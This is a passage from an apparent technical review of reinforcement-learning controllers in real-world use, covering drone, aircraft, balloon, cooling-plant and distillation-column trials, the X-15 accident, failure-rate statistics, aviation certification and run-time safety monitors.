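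Residual models have to be fitted again for each new drone or track. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) relies more on inference during flight. Its policy works from camera images, estimates the highest motor speed that the draining battery still allows, and adjusts its path accordingly. The policy reached 21 metres per second on real drones and can be transferred to a different drone without retraining.

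### A crewed fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that engineers can program to behave like other aircraft. DARPA, the US military research agency, used it to test AI in simulated air combat. Algorithms from four companies flew it in December 2022, over about 17 hours of tests (Trimble, *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by September 2023 it had made 21 test flights, some of them nose-to-nose encounters with an F-16 flown by a human.

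Safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take control, but AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, states that they never had to during the dogfights. This shows that the algorithms stayed within the limits experienced test pilots considered acceptable on a full-size aircraft, where a mistake could kill, but not how close they came to those limits.

The public record is too limited to support much more. In DARPA (2023), the programme manager reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he says was to be expected, but no major problems. Breaking Defense reports that officials withheld details such as the win-loss record on national security grounds. DefenseScoop refers to "machine learning agents", a broader term than reinforcement learning. The barrier filter described earlier, which was tested on a modified F-16, has a fuller published record, but a human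 was flying the aircraft.

### Comparing the remedies

The trials used four remedies for model mismatch, often in combination.

| Remedy | Example | What the designer needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better simulator | Plasma heating at DIII-D | An explanation of the error | Effects nobody has noticed |
| Residual model | Swift | Data from the real machine and accurate outside measurements | Conditions absent from the data |
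| Randomised parameters | InnoCube, TCV | A list of uncertain parameters and their ranges | Errors in the equations |
| Penalties for untrusted conditions | Coil currents near zero at TCV | Knowledge of where the simulator is wrong | Errors in conditions it treats as trusted |

Residual models suit machines that can operate safely before their controllers are finished. Swift needed less than a minute of flight data, but its first policy had to be good enough to complete the course, and relied on external cameras to do it. A satellite cannot make a comparable flight before launch. InnoCube's designers could have used data from orbit to correct the simulated wheels, but they wanted to find out whether the policy would work without that correction.

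Adding a penalty requires less knowledge than improving the simulator. An engineer who knows that a power supply sticks near zero current can penalize the policy for staying there without modelling why it sticks. But the penalty applies only during training. If a disturbance pushes the real machine into the untrusted region, the policy has little relevant experience, and the penalty, unlike a safety filter, cannot block its commands.

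None of these trials isolated the effect of one remedy on hardware. The DIII-D trial came closest, but other things changed as well. Randomisation is also unlikely to explain InnoCube's success, because the training left out the wheels' dead time. Feedback and a task that tolerates delay are a simpler explanation. If a wheel does nothing for 20 seconds, the satellite drifts and can turn back later. A policy that tolerates an unmodelled delay on one machine may not tolerate it on another. In TCV's most unstable plasma, a small vertical displacement nearly triples every 0.7 milliseconds, so it would grow about a thousandfold during a 5-millisecond delay.

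### What a successful trial proves

A successful trial proves that the controller can work on that machine under the conditions tested, which no simulation can prove. In the TCV experiments, a single good discharge was enough to show that a simulator without heat transport could produce a usable controller, which one could reasonably have doubted beforehand. That discharge did not show how often later ones would fail.

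The trials include too few runs to establish a low failure rate. InnoCube's 13 successes in 13 manoeuvres are compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%. This estimate assumes that the manoeuvres were independent and representative, but most started with the satellite almost still, and the two sequences took place within two days of each other.

It is also often unclear how the researchers chose the runs they report. Kaufmann and colleagues list every race and the cause of every loss, so readers can calculate a collision rate. The published tokamak results are mostly tracking errors from discharges in which the policy kept control, and these do not show how often it loses control. Outsiders know neither the results of the X-62A trials nor the criteria for success.

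Conditions were also favourable because researchers chose machines on which failure would do little damage or someone could step in. InnoCube can tumble without harm, TCV can withstand disruptions that would damage a larger tokamak, a racing drone is cheap to replace, and the X-62A had a pilot on board. This was the responsible choice, but it means that the trials provide the least evidence about machines with no safe way to fail. The backups are also largely untested. The Safety Cage never intervened in orbit, and the X-62A's pilots never had to take over in a dogfight. This reflects well on the policies, but it does not show that either backup would have acted in time.

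## Deployed systems, accidents and the evidence regulators ask for

The trials on satellites, tokamaks and aircraft lasted hours at most. A few controllers trained by reinforcement learning have run in commercial service for months, long enough for equipment to wear, sensors to drift and the season to change. The best-documented ones steer balloons, run cooling plants and operate two valves on a distillation column. These systems respond slowly, and each has a safety layer or a conventional controller around the policy.

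### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how a deep network took over the steering. The network trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In flight, it made a new decision about every minute, while a separate layer of software kept the balloon within safe limits.

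In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and another nearby with its conventional controller, StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Loon then ran a longer test over the Pacific, lasting 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, in which the controllers had to keep several balloons within 50 kilometres of one point. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. This result is more convincing because Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well. StationSeeker tended to move quickly towards the target and overshoot, while the learned controller let its balloons drift anywhere within the 50-kilometre range.

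Loon then used the network in its normal operations, but the company closed in 2021. Its fleet had passed a million flight hours by July 2019 (Candido, 2019, *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*). Almost none of those hours provide evidence about the learned controller, because it was only then making its first flights.

### Cooling plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from many combinations of settings. The program discarded combinations with uncertain predictions and those that broke the operators' limits, then sent the best remaining one to the data centre, where a local control system checked it again. Operators could end AI control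 at any time, and conventional rules would then take over. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's data center cooling system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, calls its own algorithm reinforcement learning and describes Google's as similar. The paper's algorithm estimates the energy use that would follow each action and picks the action with the lowest estimate, which fits both reinforcement learning and predictive control. The label matters mainly because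 people cite Google's savings as evidence for reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40% saving at Google drew criticism for its lack of reproducibility, and that a well-documented 17.9% cost reduction there came from model predictive control.

The experiments by Luo and colleagues are more fully documented. They took place at the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant produces the cold water that cools a building's air. Normally, hand-written rules determine which machines run and set targets for the machines' own feedback controllers. The learned program replaced these rules and set 12 quantities every five minutes, using 50 measurements.

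There was no simulator, so the program learned from the plants' own records. At each decision, an ensemble of networks scored about 100,000 candidate actions. The program kept an action only if, for each of 24 limits on future measurements,

$$\mu+\alpha\,\sigma\le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for the measured quantity, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If no action was safe, the building's ordinary rules took back control.

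The learned program and the rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The savings were 9% on the campus and 13% at the complex. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the program was compared with better rules than most buildings have.

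The safety result is less impressive. The program sometimes broke limits on the measurements, about as often as the existing rules did. Some limits were too tight for either to meet, and the building managers tolerated small violations. This is evidence that the program was no worse than the existing control, which may be enough for a building manager.

The rules had varied many settings so little that a network trained on their records could predict energy use well while ignoring those settings. Its average prediction error would look fine, but it would be useless for choosing between settings, a problem that would also matter on a more dangerous machine. The team therefore wrote tests with known answers. For example, they started with a recorded moment when the chillers' target was 42 degrees Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when the target moved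 by half a degree.

The plants also changed. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Chillers lost capacity as deposits built up inside, and regained it after cleaning. The team retrained the networks every day to keep up.

Papers on later deployments report similar savings. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in one pilot region, in a programme that began in 2021. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan et al. (2025) trained a policy on past data, then ran it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. It saved 14–21% of the cooling energy without violating any limit. Across the wider field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has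 not kept up with the algorithms. Even in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), most of the real-world cases involve cooling buildings or telephone equipment rather than controlling the grid.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The strongest case from a process plant comes from an ENEOS Materials factory in Japan, where a column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. The existing automatic controls could not manage two of the column's valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand. The automation company Yokogawa replaced this manual work with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method that uses kernel functions instead of a deep network.

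The policy first trained on a simulator of the plant. Operators then entered its suggested valve settings into the control system by hand, which let them reject bad ones. It moved the valves directly only after that stage, for 35 days in January and February 2022. A revised version started in April and ran for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated later account, describes it as still in daily use and reports that the column uses 40% less steam.

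During the first 35 days, operators phoned their manager several times to ask whether they could switch the policy off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have switched it off safely, because the plant has separate safety instruments and the ordinary control system can take over at any time.

### What the policy is responsible for

These deployments give the policy much less responsibility than a flight controller has. Unlike the plasma in TCV, a cooling plant changes so little in five minutes that a second program or a person has time to check each decision. In the commercial buildings, the policy only chooses targets, and conventional feedback loops drive the motors to reach them. A poor cooling decision normally wastes energy long before it endangers anyone, and a poor decision on a Loon balloon meant that the balloon drifted out of range.

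The records are therefore better evidence of savings than of safety. The most useful safety figure would be how often the fallback had to take over, and the company accounts of Loon, Google's data centres and the ENEOS column do not include it. They describe no accidents either, but the companies had little reason to publicise a near miss, so this public record is too limited to estimate how often learned controllers fail in service.

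### The loss of an X-15

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with a self-adjusting flight controller broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The accident has been thoroughly investigated. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller, the MH-96, had no neural network or training phase, but it adjusted its own gain (how strongly it responded to an error) in flight and relied on assumptions that failed.

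The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost nothing to push against. A fixed gain that suited one region was wrong in another. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until the loop was about to oscillate, and lowered it when an oscillation appeared. A reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, writes the signal that drove this adjustment as

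$$y=|G_f\,\delta|-k_{\text{set}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies where instability should appear, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when $y$ is positive and rises when $y$ is negative.

The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and pilots liked the result, especially during re-entry. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) also lists the conditions in which it failed. The method relied on two assumptions: that an oscillation in the filtered band always means too much gain, and that too much gain always produces one. The first assumption failed when electrical noise registered as oscillation, and the MH-96 cut the gain when the pilot needed it. The second failed when large commands saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain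 rose further. The surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second, and once the controller commanded a faster rate, the oscillation sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one could remove control of the other. On two earlier flights, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence on the last flight.

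| Time after launch | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 min 0 s | A motor in an experiment on the wing begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports two malfunction lights |
| 1 min 33 s | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 19 s | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual thrusters but leaves the MH-96 on |
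| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft breaks up |

Thirty-six seconds before Adams reported the spin, ground control had told him he was in "real good shape".

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, which had already survived a spin. They think switching off the MH-96 controller would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also blame management, which had not required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions, and ground control, which had clear signs of trouble and could have aborted the flight.

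Dydek and colleagues give it a larger role. In their simulation, one control surface loses 80% of its effect 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft then drifts off its heading, enters a spin and oscillates, much as the real one did. They argue that the damaged aircraft differed too much from the one the MH-96 was designed for. The simulation shows that such a loss would have been enough to cause a crash, but not that the loss occurred. It also did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, perhaps because the simulated controller lacked the pilot's recovery techniques.

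They then gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof, and it completed the flight. This test is far too narrow to support their conclusion that all of the about 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The controller's equations include a term for lost control effectiveness, so the test covered a fault the controller was designed to handle. The test did not include a confusing display, an overloaded pilot or a ground crew that missed the warnings.

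NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

### How many hours a failure rate takes

The MH-96 had completed 64 flights without losing an aircraft, which sounds reassuring. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour and that separate hours are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

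$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The same rule works for flights. After 64 flights without a loss, the true loss rate could have been as high as 3/64, or about one loss in every 21 flights. The flights averaged about 12 minutes, so the whole record came to roughly 13 hours.

The table applies the rule to the deployments described above, on the assumption that nothing failed.

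| Record | Hours | Highest compatible failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENEOS column, first 35 days | 840 | One in 280 hours |
| Zhan et al., data centre | 2,000 | One in 670 hours |
| Loon, Pacific test | 3,000 | One in 1,000 hours |
| One machine running for a year | 8,760 | One in 2,900 hours |

A member of the ENEOS team puts the policy's reliability at "100%", but even a year without a failure would be compatible with an average rate of about three failures a year.

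For large airliners, the usual target for failures that would destroy the aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate through operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. If one failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The tens of millions of simulated hours used to train Loon's network would fall short by a factor of about a hundred, and they test the controller only against the simulator.

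In practice the evidence is weaker still, because hours are rarely independent. Loon's 3,000 hours over 39 days correspond to about three balloons in the air at once, all near the same point and in much the same winds. If the policy had a weakness in some rare wind pattern and none of the three balloons encountered it, their flights would provide little more evidence than one balloon's. Two thousand hours in a single data centre have the same limitation.

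### When the count starts again

A record of safe hours applies only to one version of a policy on one system. Retraining lets a policy follow a changing plant, but it also makes the policy a different function of its measurements, and the statistics give no basis for counting the old version's hours toward the new one. The ENEOS policy changed after its first 35 days, and before the Pacific test Loon replaced the network it had flown over Peru. The program of Luo and colleagues changed daily, so each version had at most 24 hours of operation, which is too little to rule out an average of one failure every eight hours.

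Changes to the machine have a similar effect. A recalibrated sensor gives the same policy different inputs, and a new data centre gives it different dynamics. Fixing the cause of an accident also restarts the count of operating hours, since the repaired system has not run yet.

An engineer can keep some of the old evidence by showing that a change could not have made the system less safe. For instance, a fixed limit on the size of every command still holds after retraining. This argument is harder to make for an unchanged safety filter, because a new policy can bring the system into unfamiliar states.

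### What aviation authorities accept

Since testing cannot demonstrate such low rates, certification relies mostly on evidence about design. Under the current software standard, DO-178C, developers must trace code back to written requirements. This works badly for a neural network, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight.

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second issue of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works in a team with one. A policy that flies an aircraft with no human oversight would go beyond both levels. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, as AIN reported. The proposal is part of a rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning.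 Reinforcement learning is to come later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The industry bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of the gaps in the standard, has a target of 30 June 2027. A manufacturer that wants to certify a reinforcement learning policy in late 2026 therefore has no finished European rule or joint standard to follow.

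Leaving reinforcement learning until later makes sense because it requires different evidence from supervised learning. In supervised learning, engineers have examples with correct answers, so they can check that the examples cover the intended conditions and hold some back for testing. A reinforcement learning policy produces its own examples by acting in a simulator, and a reward takes the place of correct answers. The evidence then has to show that the simulator is accurate enough and that the reward matches what the designers want. A company could train a second network to imitate the finished policy and call that supervised learning, but this would only show that the second network copies the policy faithfully.

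The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The distinction matters because a record of safe hours can grow only while the system stays fixed. The agency favours introducing AI gradually, and the roadmap sets out plans rather than requirements.

### Certifying only the backup

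Run-time assurance avoids some of these difficulties by not certifying the policy. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes a monitor that watches an unverified complex function, such as a neural network, and switches to a simpler, verified recovery function before the aircraft can leave its safe limits. The switching filters on the Berkeley quadrotors and the Safety Cage on the InnoCube satellite followed the same principle.

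The attraction is that established methods can deal with a short monitor program and a conventional backup. The policy can be as complicated as its designers like, and they can retrain it without repeating all the work. The failure rates also multiply. If the policy needs correcting $r$ times an hour, and the monitor or backup fails in a fraction $q$ of those cases, the rate of accidents is

$$\lambda=r\,q.$$

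If a policy needs correcting once in 1,000 hours and its backup fails once in a million attempts, the system meets the target of one failure in a billion hours.

This saves testing only if engineers prove that the backup works or provoke takeovers deliberately. If they wait for takeovers to happen, they need as many hours as before, because showing that $q$ is below one in a million takes three million successful takeovers, which at one every 1,000 hours would take three billion hours. A test rig that provokes one a minute would need less than six years, and ten rigs would need about seven months, although engineers would again have to consider how closely the rigs resemble the aircraft.

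The multiplication also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does. Suppose one in every thousand corrections is needed because of a fault that also disables the monitor. Then $q$ is at least one in a thousand, and the accident rate is at least one in a million hours, a thousand times the target. The X-15 had this problem when one electrical fault affected the flight controls, the computer behind the pilot's instruments and the data ground control was watching.

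### The monitor's model

The main objection to certifying only the backup is that the monitor needs a model too. It has to switch while the backup can still succeed, and the right moment depends on how the system behaves before the backup takes effect. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C, the backup cooling takes ten minutes to take effect, and the temperature rises by at most 0.3°C a minute. The monitor then has to switch by 24°C. If deposits in the cooling equipment let the temperature rise by 0.5°C a minute, the room reaches 29°C, even though the monitor and backup both worked as verified.

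The objection is correct, but the monitor still has an advantage because its model can be far simpler than the simulator that trained the policy. In this example, the model consists of two numbers that an engineer can measure, add a margin to and recheck every month, which nobody can do for each weight in a network. A monitor can also compare its predictions with measurements during operation, as the local test on the Berkeley drones did, but this helps only if a mismatch shows up early enough to act on.

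The drawback of a larger margin is that the backup takes over more often. If the server room's monitor allowed for a rise of 0.5°C a minute, it would switch to the backup at 22°C, and a policy that saves energy by running the room at 23°C would never be in control.

Run-time assurance also depends on having a safe fallback. Google's operators can return to their old rules, and ENEOS can return to its ordinary control system. A damaged aircraft may not have a safe fallback. If one control surface loses 80% of its effectiveness, as in the simulation by Dydek and colleagues, a backup controller certified for the intact aircraft also relies on the wrong model.
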